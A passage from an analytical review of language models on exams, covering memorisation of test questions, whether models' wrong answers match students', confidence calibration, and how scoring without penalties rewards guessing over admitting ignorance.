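Qwen3.5-122B is also a 2026 model, but Lasik and colleagues made it answer with a single letter, with no written working. Afrasyab's prompt made the task easier by telling the models that the answer might not be listed. Afrasyab's four models still chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time on 200 short questions from Indian medical entrance exams. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) reports a similar difference between generations. When no option was valid, GPT-4.1-mini declined to choose one 69% of the time and GPT-5-mini 86%, although both answered more than 95% of ordinary questions correctly.

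### Exams the models could not have seen

Newton and colleagues also wrote 62 new questions in the style of the licensing exams. GPT-4o got 60 right, or 97%, with a Wilson interval from 89% to 99%. It had scored 90% on the public Step 1 paper and about 93% on the British one, so there is no sign that its scores depended on having seen the questions before. The comparison is inexact because no students took the new questions, which may have been easier than the public ones.

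Another part of the study shows that GPT-4o's difficulty reading labelled pictures could easily be mistaken for a reliance on memory. The researchers wrote 14 pairs of new questions, with both versions in each pair testing the same knowledge. In one version the options were words, such as the names of brain regions, and in the other they were letters on a picture. GPT-4o got 13 of the 14 right in words but only 2 with the labelled pictures. When asked just to name the labelled parts in ten pictures, it identified 25 of 66. GPT-4o had seen neither version before, so its trouble was with reading the labels, but someone who tested only the labelled pictures might have concluded that it failed on anything new.

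Japanese university entrance exams have new questions every year, and models' scores can be compared with those of applicants who have prepared intensively. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) describes a test by the company LifePrompt, which gave the 2026 exams to ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 on the University of Tokyo's exam for its medical track, with full marks in mathematics. The best applicant scored 453. At Kyoto University, ChatGPT beat the top applicant by 771 to 734 in law and by 1,176 to 1,098 in medicine. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had failed the University of Tokyo exam.

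The article states that all three models beat every applicant, but its figures show this only for ChatGPT. They show that Claude passed on every track.

The University of Tokyo held its exam in February 2026, after all three models had been released, so the questions could not have been in their original training text. However, the article does not mention whether the models had web access. Japanese cram schools publish sample answers soon after the exam, and a model that could search for them would have had an unfair advantage.

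Copying published answers is unlikely to be the main explanation, however, given the pattern of marks. According to the article, the AI scored only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history, compared with 90% in English. Teachers from a cram school marked the essays. A model that was copying should have done much better on them.

Other results on new exams are similar. The best models made few or no mistakes on the April 2025 LSAT and the Spanish health exams of January 2026.

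New questions can still resemble old ones. Newton and colleagues point out that there are only so many ways to test a core principle, and a model trained on thousands of past questions has in effect practised for the next exam. This does not make the comparison with applicants unfair, since they practise on past papers too, but it makes a good score on a new exam weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar kinds of problems.

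### How much memory can explain

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested more directly whether models had memorized questions. They showed 12 models only the answer options of 2,576 public medical questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%.

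Some of these successes probably came from inference, since the options can contain strong clues to the answer. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right answer 35.6% of the time when it saw the four options without the question, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best in medical ethics, where options that mention informed consent tend to be right.

Models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate, on average, on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. This gives a rough estimate of how much memory adds to a score. A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on the two groups, so the familiar questions raise it by their share of the total times the difference in accuracy. For a model that can reconstruct 26.8% of the questions, this is

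$$0.268 \times 7.4 \approx 2.0$$

percentage points. The true contribution could be smaller, because easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. It could also be larger, because a model may remember the answer to a question that it cannot reconstruct from the options.

When Nananukul and Kejriwal asked the questions without their options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of the fall occurred because some questions make little sense without options. But a model that had memorised the answers along with the questions would not need the options, so the result is evidence against memorisation as the main source of the high scores. The advantage on questions that the models could reconstruct grew to 14.5 points. By the same calculation, this would add about four points to the score without options.

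Lasik and colleagues tested for contamination with a quiz in which a model must pick out a question's original wording from among altered versions. For Llama-3.3-70B, they estimated that 17.5% to 18% of the questions on the 2015 Polish exams were contaminated, and 13.5% to 18% of those on the 2026 exams. The model was released more than a year before the 2026 exams, so the estimate for those exams must be a false positive. The 2015 estimate is barely higher, so there is little sign that the model remembered the older questions. The quiz also checks only whether a model recognizes the questions, which are easier to find online than the answers.

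Memorizing particular questions probably adds only a few points to recent models' scores on well-known medical exams. A few points could have made the difference in some of the narrow passes of 2023. But memorization cannot explain ChatGPT's scores near 60% on the USMLE in the study by Kung and colleagues, because those questions came out after its training data ended.

Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and the share could be larger in other subjects. It is most likely to be larger for the popular physics textbook on which o4-mini scored 90%.

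## Whether model errors resemble beginners' errors

Researchers often compare a language model's wrong answers with those of beginners, as Kortemeyer did with ChatGPT's mistakes in physics. This comparison can mean three things, each of which requires different evidence.

Model errors could resemble beginners' errors in three ways. Models may make some of the same errors as beginners, which a few clear examples can establish. They may also choose the same wrong options as students more often than chance predicts, which researchers can check only with data on what students chose. Finally, models may go wrong for the same reasons as beginners. This is the hardest to establish, because two test takers can pick the same wrong option for different reasons.

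In an example from *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Bauer, 2026), a short Python program creates an empty list, then checks whether the list contains anything and whether its first item is 1. Python stops checking as soon as the first condition fails, so the program prints "safe" without an error. A beginner who thinks Python always checks both conditions will expect an error message, because an empty list has no first item. A model could give the same wrong answer for another reason, for instance because its training text often shows this error message next to programs that look up items in empty lists.

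### What makes someone a novice

Much of the research on beginners in physics goes back to a card-sorting experiment. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The problems came from an early edition of *Fundamentals of Physics*, the textbook that Bralin and Rebello later used to test o4-mini. Both groups had to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them.

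The undergraduates, whom the researchers called novices, sorted the problems by what they were about. All eight grouped two problems with rotating discs, and seven grouped two with blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students sorted the problems by the law of physics needed to solve them. Six of them paired two problems that look quite different but both require conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer to sort the cards, 18 minutes on average compared with 12 for the undergraduates.

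For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately, so two problems could share a story but need different laws. One novice labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because their stories mentioned energy, although they required conservation of momentum.

A novice in this sense has taken a course and may know the formulas, but chooses among them by the objects and words in the question. Novices may differ less sharply from experts than the original experiment suggests. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* points out that the original novices were only eight volunteers. Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes in that study, and their results contrasted with the original ones.

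### Right principles and wrong answers

*ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics* (Wheeler and Scherr, 2023) found that ChatGPT's answers were consistent with an accurate understanding of theory but often wrong about the situation in the question. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt give a longer account in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, which also covers chemistry. They tested ChatGPT several times on a concept inventory in each subject, with the questions' figures described in words. It averaged 51% on the Force Concept Inventory and 55% on the chemistry test.

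One chemistry question is about two half-litre samples of sugar water, one taken before and one after someone adds more water to the solution. ChatGPT correctly wrote that the extra water lowers the concentration, but then contradicted this by concluding that both samples would contain the same number of sugar molecules.

In the FCI question about a puck that receives a sideways kick, ChatGPT added the two speeds directly. If the puck slides at 3 metres per second and the kick alone would give it 4, its final speed is 5 metres per second because the two motions are at right angles, but ChatGPT's method would give 7. Wheeler and colleagues list this error among students' common difficulties.

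In another question, a rocket drifts through space and then fires its engine at a right angle to its motion. ChatGPT answered that the rocket would move in a circle at constant speed. It actually speeds up, because the engine keeps pushing in the same direction. The answer would be right for a rocket in orbit, and Wheeler and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had mistaken one standard type of question for another. Of all ChatGPT's errors, this one is most like what the novices did in the card-sorting experiment, where they also relied on the objects in a problem.

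ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses were less typical of a beginner. Many beginners believe that the more active body pushes harder, which contradicts Newton's third law, but ChatGPT scored 88% on questions about that law. It scored only 19% on questions about the second law. Wheeler and colleagues compared its answers with published descriptions of student difficulties, not with students' answers. Their examples show that ChatGPT made some of the same errors as beginners, but not what share of its errors these were.

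GPT-4's explanations show why the chosen letter alone can mislead. In *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 screenshots of the 30 FCI questions and asked each one 40 times, each time in a new chat. The per-question results add up to 686 correct answers out of 1,200, or 57%. GPT-4 had scored 93% when West described the figures in words.

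One question shows someone swinging a steel ball in a circle on a string, which then breaks. In all 40 attempts, GPT-4 correctly explained that the ball would continue in a straight line along the tangent, but chose a path that does not match this description. In a similar question about a ball leaving a curved channel, it wrote that the ball would move in a straight line and then chose a curved path. A student who thinks the ball keeps curving would choose the same option, so anyone who saw only the letter would record a misconception, although GPT-4 had actually misread the drawing.

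GPT-4 also made mistakes in the physics itself. Beginners often think that a moving object needs a force to keep it going, an idea that historians call impetus. When GPT-4 had to name the forces on a tennis ball in flight, several of its explanations included the force of the racquet's hit, which ends when the ball leaves the strings. It answered this question correctly in 5 of 40 attempts. It also wrote that friction increases as a box speeds up. But on the four questions about Newton's third law, it was right in 156 of 160 attempts. Its errors were a mixture of beginners' mistakes and misread drawings, and the researchers had no student data to compare them with.

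### How to measure a match

Suppose a multiple-choice question has three wrong options, and 60% of the students who get it wrong choose the first, 25% the second and 15% the third. A model that got the question wrong would choose the first a third of the time if it picked among the wrong options at random, and 60% of the time if its errors followed the same proportions as the students'.

| How the model chooses its wrong answers | Share that match the commonest student error |
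|---|---|
| At random among all three distractors | 33% |
| At random between the two more popular distractors | 50% |
| In the same proportions as students | 60% |
| Always the students' favourite | 100% |

A match above 33% does not by itself show a shared misconception. The second row describes a model that rules out the least plausible option and guesses among the rest. The last row describes a model that picks the students' most common wrong answer more often than the students do.

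The figure for student-like errors differs from question to question, so researchers have to calculate it for the questions that the models got wrong. If a set of models makes N errors, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

where wᵢ is the share of students' wrong answers that went to the most popular distractor on the question where error i occurred.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested openly available Llama and Qwen models of very different sizes on 3,202 four-option questions in six subject areas, from biology and mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them got it right. When the models saw all the options and answered with a letter, between 49% and 59% of their errors matched the students' most common error. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce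 a match about 33% of the time, and with hundreds of errors per model, chance cannot explain so large a difference.

Liu and colleagues do not report the figure for student-like errors, but they give another measure that allows a rough estimate. For each error, they divided the share of students who chose the model's option by the share who chose the most popular distractor. The averages fit a pattern in which the second most popular distractor attracts about two thirds as many students as the first, and the third about a sixth as many. The first would then get

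$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.67 + 0.16} \approx 55\%$$

of students' wrong answers. This assumes that the pattern is the same on every question, which it certainly is not, but it suggests that the models' errors were spread over the distractors in roughly the same way as the students'.

Liu and colleagues found a weaker resemblance when they compared the probability a model gave each distractor with the share of students who chose it. The correlations were only 0.28 to 0.37 for the five models in their main comparison. This measure covers all questions, including those the models got right. A model's errors can therefore be fairly similar to students' errors even if its probabilities don't predict well how popular each distractor is.

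### The Spanish specialty exams

Much stronger models made similar choices when they erred on text questions. García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared the models' wrong answers on the January 2026 exams with those of the candidates. The four exams had 839 valid questions. On the questions with data on candidates' choices, the 12 versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 made 672 errors in total, and in 63.7% of these the model chose the wrong answer most popular among candidates.

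The researchers compared this share with a "plausibility-weighted" baseline of 64.9%, for which they weighted each distractor by its share of the candidates' wrong answers. The baseline therefore corresponds to the 60% in the example above, not to the 33% expected from random choice. The difference was −1.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.5 to 2.2), so the data are compatible with no difference.

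The models chose among the distractors much as candidates did, and they chose the most popular one almost twice as often as chance would predict. The lack of a difference is therefore evidence of similarity. García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude only that the result establishes neither shared misconceptions nor a systematic difference. They are right that it does not establish the reasons for the errors, but they understate how closely the models' choices agreed with the candidates'.

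The confidence interval is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the 672 errors were independent. They came from only about 160 questions, since several versions often missed the same one. The researchers also chose this baseline after seeing the data.

The models tended to get the same questions wrong as candidates did. On 147 questions, about 18% of the total, the most popular answer among candidates was wrong. The models averaged 79.5% on these questions and 96.2% on the rest, so these questions accounted for more than half of all the models' errors. When the models got one of them wrong, they chose the candidates' most popular answer about two thirds of the time.

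Still, the models and the candidates differed considerably in which questions were difficult for them, although when the models erred, they mostly chose the same wrong options as the candidates. In a simulation of models that have difficulty with the same questions as people but do better on all of them, human and model item facility had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.40 in the real data. All 12 real versions correctly answered 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right, compared with 51 in the simulation. (This is a different set of 147 questions from the earlier one, although the two share 77 questions.)

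Some of the agreement may come from faulty questions. Expert teachers agreed with the official answer on 88% to 97% of the questions, depending on the exam. If the official answer is wrong or another option is equally good, well-prepared candidates and models will be marked wrong for the same reasonable answer. Claude Opus classified 253 of the errors, attributing 12 to such faults, 99 to missing knowledge and 68 to faulty reasoning. No clinician checked these labels, and Claude Sonnet often classified the errors differently.

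The comparison also used people competing for places in specialist training rather than beginners. Most of the wrong options that attract them would probably mean little to a first-year student. The study is good evidence that models choose wrong options as people do, but only indirect evidence that they make the same kinds of errors as beginners.

### A physics test that no model had seen

The agreement between models and students largely disappeared on a test full of drawings. Tufino and colleagues used a new concept inventory on relative motion, with 21 questions about how things look from boats, trains and falling boxes. The questions had not appeared online when the researchers tested the models in December 2025 and January 2026. They compared the models' answers with those of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento, who had taken the test after being taught the material.

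The researchers gave each model a screenshot of each question 30 times. The model had to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose an option.

| Test taker | Average score | Questions right in all 30 runs | Questions right in fewer than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 73% | 10 | 5 |
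| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 85% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 86% | 11 | 2 |
| Students | 62% | one answer each | one answer each |

Both Gemini models ran with reasoning on. The researchers turned reasoning off for GPT-5.2 in the main test because OpenAI's interface does not let users set the temperature while the model reasons. The scores are therefore not a fair ranking of the three models.

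GPT-5.2 got one question wrong in all 30 runs, although about 84% of the students got it right. A drone flies at a right angle to the course of a boat, and the question is how the drone's speed seen from the boat compares with its ordinary speed. If the drone flies at speed w and the boat moves at speed v, the speed seen from the boat is

$$\sqrt{v^2 + w^2}$$

This is always greater than w. For example, it is 5 metres per second when the boat moves at 3 and the drone at 4. Students can find the answer without numbers, because the boat's motion only adds a sideways component.

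GPT-5.2 misread the drawing and described the drone as also moving partly along the boat's course. If this part of its motion has speed u, the speed seen from the boat is

$$\sqrt{(u - v)^2 + w^2}$$

while the drone's ordinary speed is √(u² + w²). The speed seen from the boat is now greater if v is more than twice u, and smaller if v is less than twice u. GPT-5.2 always chose the option that the answer depends on the actual speeds, which is correct for the scene it had described. The researchers found an error in the description of the picture in all 30 runs and no error in the physics in any of them. Reasoning hardly helped, and GPT-5.2's score on this question stayed near zero even at the high setting.

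Only 9% of students chose the most popular distractor on this question, and GPT-5.2 chose a different one. The table below shows the same comparison for every question that GPT-5.2 got wrong at least once without reasoning. The percentages are shares of all answers, including correct ones.

| Question | GPT-5.2's commonest wrong option | Students' commonest wrong option | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
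| 4 (drone and boat) | C (100%) | B (9%) | No |
| 15 (water on a smooth slope) | E (93%) | A (30%) | No |
| 16 (water on a rough slope) | A (70%) | C (24%) | No |
| 21 (orbital motion) | D (57%) | A (10%) | No |
| 20 | B (47%) | A (42%) | No |
| 17 (pendulum in free fall) | B (40%) | A (27%) | No |
| 2 | D (23%) | A (15%) | No |
| 1 (acceleration in a body's own frame) | B (20%) | B (13%) | Yes |
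| 10 | A (17%) | A (12%) | Yes |
| 6 (apple seen from a train) | B (13%) | B (43%) | Yes |
| 13 | B (3%) | B (24%) | Yes |

GPT-5.2's most common wrong option matched the students' on 4 of these 11 questions, but on none of the 6 it missed most often. The four matching options account for only 16 of its roughly 168 wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash matched the students on 1 of 4 questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 2 of 5. Choosing at random among three or four wrong options would produce about the same shares. With so few questions, though, a moderate resemblance could easily have gone undetected.

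Tufino and colleagues also emphasise that a model usually kept to one wrong option, while the students' errors were spread over several. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because the researchers asked one model the same question 30 times but asked 267 students once each. A student who took the test 30 times might keep making the same mistake. The models' answers were also less spread out because more of them were correct.

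The study's comparison with students has other limits. The students read the questions in Italian and the models read them in English, and a single researcher judged what had gone wrong in most of the answers. In a preliminary check, however, two researchers agreed on 538 of 540 such judgements.

The causes of the errors are better evidence that models' mistakes differ from students'. All of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers resulted from misread pictures. GPT-5.2 without reasoning also made some mistakes in physics, but most of these disappeared with reasoning on. Its score on the pendulum question, for example, rose from 60% to 100%. As reasoning removes physics mistakes, misread pictures cause a larger share of the remaining errors, which are likely to look less like those of students.

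One of GPT-5.2's errors seems to have required more knowledge than a beginner has. The first English version of question 1 referred to a frame of reference "comoving" with a body. GPT-5.2 answered the question correctly in only one of 30 runs, apparently because it read "comoving" in a technical sense from special relativity. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the score rose to 80%.

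The apple question asks how a falling apple moves as seen from a train that is just starting to accelerate. It moves in a slanted straight line, but 43% of the students chose a parabola, and so did GPT-5.2 in four runs. GPT-5.2 may have chosen it for the same reason as the students. In one of these runs, it first derived the straight line and then switched to a parabola because the apple was a projectile. A novice who relies on the objects in a question could make the same mistake.

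### Why the wrong answers overlap

The models' training text may contain students' errors, because teaching materials describe common misconceptions and people repeat them online as fact. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested how much models have learned about such errors by asking them to predict which wrong answer students choose most often. The models had moderate success, but on questions with four distractors only one reached the baseline, and most did no better than chance at predicting the distractor that students choose least often.

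A simpler explanation is that some distractors are more plausible than others. Test takers who know part of the answer can rule out the weak options, which leaves them with the same tempting ones. If a model and a student both rule out the same one of three distractors and guess among the remaining options, their wrong answers will match 50% of the time, even if they share no misconception.

The study by Liu and colleagues helps to compare the two explanations because the researchers also scored each option separately, by the probability the model assigned to its text after the question. With this method, the model's errors matched the students' most common error 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 49% to 59% when all the options were shown together. The first range is slightly above chance (33%), as would be expected if training text makes popular errors somewhat more probable. The larger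 increase from showing all the options fits the idea that models choose the most plausible of the available answers.

This comparison is not conclusive, because scoring the options separately is also a worse way to find out what a model would answer. The largest Qwen model made 1,323 errors with this method and 435 when it answered with a letter. Many of the additional errors probably reflect the wording or style of the options, which would weaken any resemblance to students' errors.

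Both explanations apply mainly to questions that a model can read correctly. When a model misreads a drawing, it answers a different question from the one the students saw, and its choice of distractor depends on the misreading. This would explain why the results from Spain and Trento differ so much, since only 58 of the 839 Spanish questions came with an image, while many of the relativity questions depended on a drawing. The subjects and comparison groups also differed, so the images may not be the whole explanation.

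### Whether the reasons are the same

In 2023, ChatGPT's misconceptions were inconsistent across questions about the same idea, but this does not clearly distinguish it from beginners. *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023) notes that learners' intuitive ideas about physics also typically depend on the context. A better test would give students and models the same questions about one idea in different situations and compare where each goes wrong.

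In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) tried a version of the card-sorting experiment. He asked GPT-5 Thinking to sort 60 questions from two of his final exams by how similar their solutions were. It formed groups such as forces and Newton's laws, energy and work, and electric circuits. He concluded that the model did not sort the questions as a novice would, because it grouped them by solution method rather than superficial features.

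The test was easier than the original experiment because exam questions from a whole year differ in their objects as well as their laws. Someone who looked only at the objects could also put the circuits in one group and the fluids in another. The fluids group even combined problems that need different laws. Problems like those in the second experiment by Chi and colleagues, where the same objects appear with different laws, would have been more informative.

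Kortemeyer also used a problem that exposes how beginners calculate. A 60-kilogram woman stands on a scale in a lift that weighs 815 kilograms including the scale, and the cable pulls upwards with a force of 9,410 newtons. The scale shows her share of the total mass multiplied by this force:

$$\frac{60}{875} \times 9410 \approx 645 \text{ newtons}$$

Students then have to find the reading on the Moon with the same pull from the cable, and the reading on Earth for a toddler who weighs a fifth as much as the woman. The reading on the Moon is the same because the strength of gravity does not appear in the formula, but students who put numbers into equations straight away calculate everything again. The correct reading for the toddler is about 137 newtons. Many students are tempted to divide 645 by five, which gives 129 newtons, but this ignores the change in total mass.

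GPT-5 Thinking worked with symbols, noticed that gravity cancels out and avoided both mistakes. Kortemeyer had written about the problem in 2016, so the solution may have been in the training text. When he asked the model to act like an undergraduate, its explanations became more casual, but its method hardly changed.

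## Confidence in wrong answers

A wrong answer does less harm when it is marked as uncertain, because the reader then has a reason to check it. Exam scores don't show whether wrong answers are marked this way. Two models can both score 85% on the same exam even if one reports low confidence in most of its mistakes and the other reports 99% confidence in all of its mistakes.

### What calibration measures

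Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 80 of them are right. Its confidence is 15 percentage points too high. To summarise such gaps, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

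Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, acc_b is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are correct, that group has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the error over all 200 answers is 7.5 points.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated without helping to identify its wrong answers. A model that attaches 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

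"Confidence" can refer to the tone of an answer, to a percentage that the model writes when asked, or to an estimate that researchers calculate, for example from the probabilities of the model's tokens or from how often its repeated answers agree. These can disagree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply gave only a date, with no expression of doubt, although the differences between the replies showed that the model was guessing.

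Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not expose every error. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, 100 times each. On two questions, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. A confidence estimate based on how often the model's answers agree would be 100% for both.

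### How well confidence predicts correctness

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating whether a reasoning model's answer is right, using six models that anyone can download and nearly 62,000 questions in medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The results for five of the methods, averaged over models and test sets, are below.

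| Source of the confidence estimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated by the model | 27.9 points | 0.603 |
| Model's internal states at intermediate answers | 19.7 points | 0.598 |
| Token probabilities | 17.8 points | 0.639 |
| Text of the reasoning | 16.0 points | 0.672 |
| Text of the reasoning, divided into steps | 14.8 points | 0.670 |

The stated percentages had the largest calibration error, partly because the researchers trained the other methods on 10,000 questions with known answers, from which those methods could learn how often the models were right. The stated percentages were not corrected in this way. Lowering them all by a fixed amount would probably reduce the calibration error, but it would hardly change the AUROC.

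The best AUROC was 0.672, which means that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one in about two out of three pairs, compared with one out of two by chance. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the high-confidence answers from almost every method were hardly more likely to be right than the rest.

The benchmark uses 1,000 questions from the Zurich law exams, but only to train the estimators. The law questions in the test came from LegalBench, so the results do not show how well any method works on a law exam. The models were also small, with at most 33 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and had to finish within 4,096 tokens, so leading models may do better.

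Larger models can still be badly overconfident on particular questions. Reid and Galloway asked ChatGPT each Force Concept Inventory question ten times and found that it sometimes reported 99% confidence on questions it never answered correctly. After ten failures in ten attempts, the Wilson interval for the probability of a right answer runs from 0% to 28%, so chance cannot explain the gap between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model would fail about one in every 100 questions on which it was 99% confident, and might fail that one every time, but a test of only 30 questions would usually include no such case.

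The choice of questions strongly affects calibration. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91% and had a calibration error of 84 points, while Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% and had an error of 50 points. These numbers probably exaggerate the models' overconfidence on an ordinary exam, since even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong.

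### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, blame part of the problem on how people mark models' answers. They also show that training on text leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors, because many facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before further training.

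Further training could teach a model to reply "I don't know" in such cases. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, used this rule. Under it, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Students face the same incentive on exams without negative marking.

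*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

As a remedy, the researchers propose to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and state this rule in the question. A blank still earns zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering has a positive expected score when

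$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1 − t reduces this to p > t, so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The 2025 paper gives two, a misprint that the revised version corrects to three.) A candidate with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of +0.6 under ordinary marking, and so should answer. Under the penalised rule, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the candidate should leave the question blank.

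| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at a 60% chance | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Leave blank |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Leave blank |

Existing multiple-choice exams need little change to measure how often a model answers wrongly rather than abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), for example, describes a test in which researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option to four-option questions from MedQA and GPQA.

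To show how ordinary marking discourages caution, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did not, the question counted as unanswered. The results below are approximate and inferred from the published scores.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
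|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by seven points. Most people who need reliable facts would accept this trade, but the model would rank lower on accuracy.

The experiment does not show that such rankings are why models still guess. Developers choose their own training rewards and can penalise wrong answers regardless of how others score their models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than an older model on SimpleQA because it left many questions unanswered. Such rankings do give developers an incentive to build models that guess, but nobody has measured how much of the guessing this explains.

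Another objection is that a penalty only helps a model that can estimate its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, makes this point, and the poor results for stated confidence suggest that it matters. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely specify a threshold when they ask a question, and that scoring answers only as right, wrong or blank ignores how serious a mistake is.

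### Whether models respond to a penalty

Current models react to stated penalties, but too weakly. When Kalai and colleagues added the rule to the SimpleQA questions, the four models in the table generally left more questions unanswered as the threshold rose. With a penalty of one point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models had negative scores when they answered each question only once, which is worse than leaving the whole test blank.

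Wang and colleagues told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and a set of school mathematics problems. The size of the penalty had almost no effect on how often the models answered. At 100 points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 99%, but the models still answered almost everything. An extra instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

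The researchers then decided for the models whether to answer, counting an answer only if the stated confidence was above the threshold. This raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, but all ten scores stayed below zero, the score for answering no questions. The models had therefore ignored their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer, and that confidence was also too high to prevent negative scores.

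The two studies may disagree because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller or cheaper models, and many of their questions required a long solution. A gap in knowledge, such as a missing date, may be easier to recognise than a mistake in a solution that looks complete.

Other evidence suggests that some form of confidence does affect whether a model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B was more likely to decline a question when its confidence was low. When given no threshold, it declined about half of the questions on which its confidence was 39%. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, since a model can have its own threshold and still fail to raise it when errors are penalized more heavily.

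### Four medical finals with negative marking

Universities that use negative marking usually set much smaller penalties. In *When AI models take the exam*, Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues (2025) gave five models the final exams of four medical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain. Each question had four options, and a wrong answer lost the model a quarter or a third of a point. In the prompt, the researchers stated the penalty, told the model to omit an answer if unsure, and asked it to maximise its score. Each model took every exam twice.

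| Course | Penalty | Students' average | Best student | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory medicine | 0.25 | 5.78 | 8.70 | 7.46–9.04 |
| Neurology | 0.33 | 7.32 | 9.73 | 8.80–9.87 |
| Infectious diseases | 0.25 | 4.28 | 7.85 | 8.75–9.88 |
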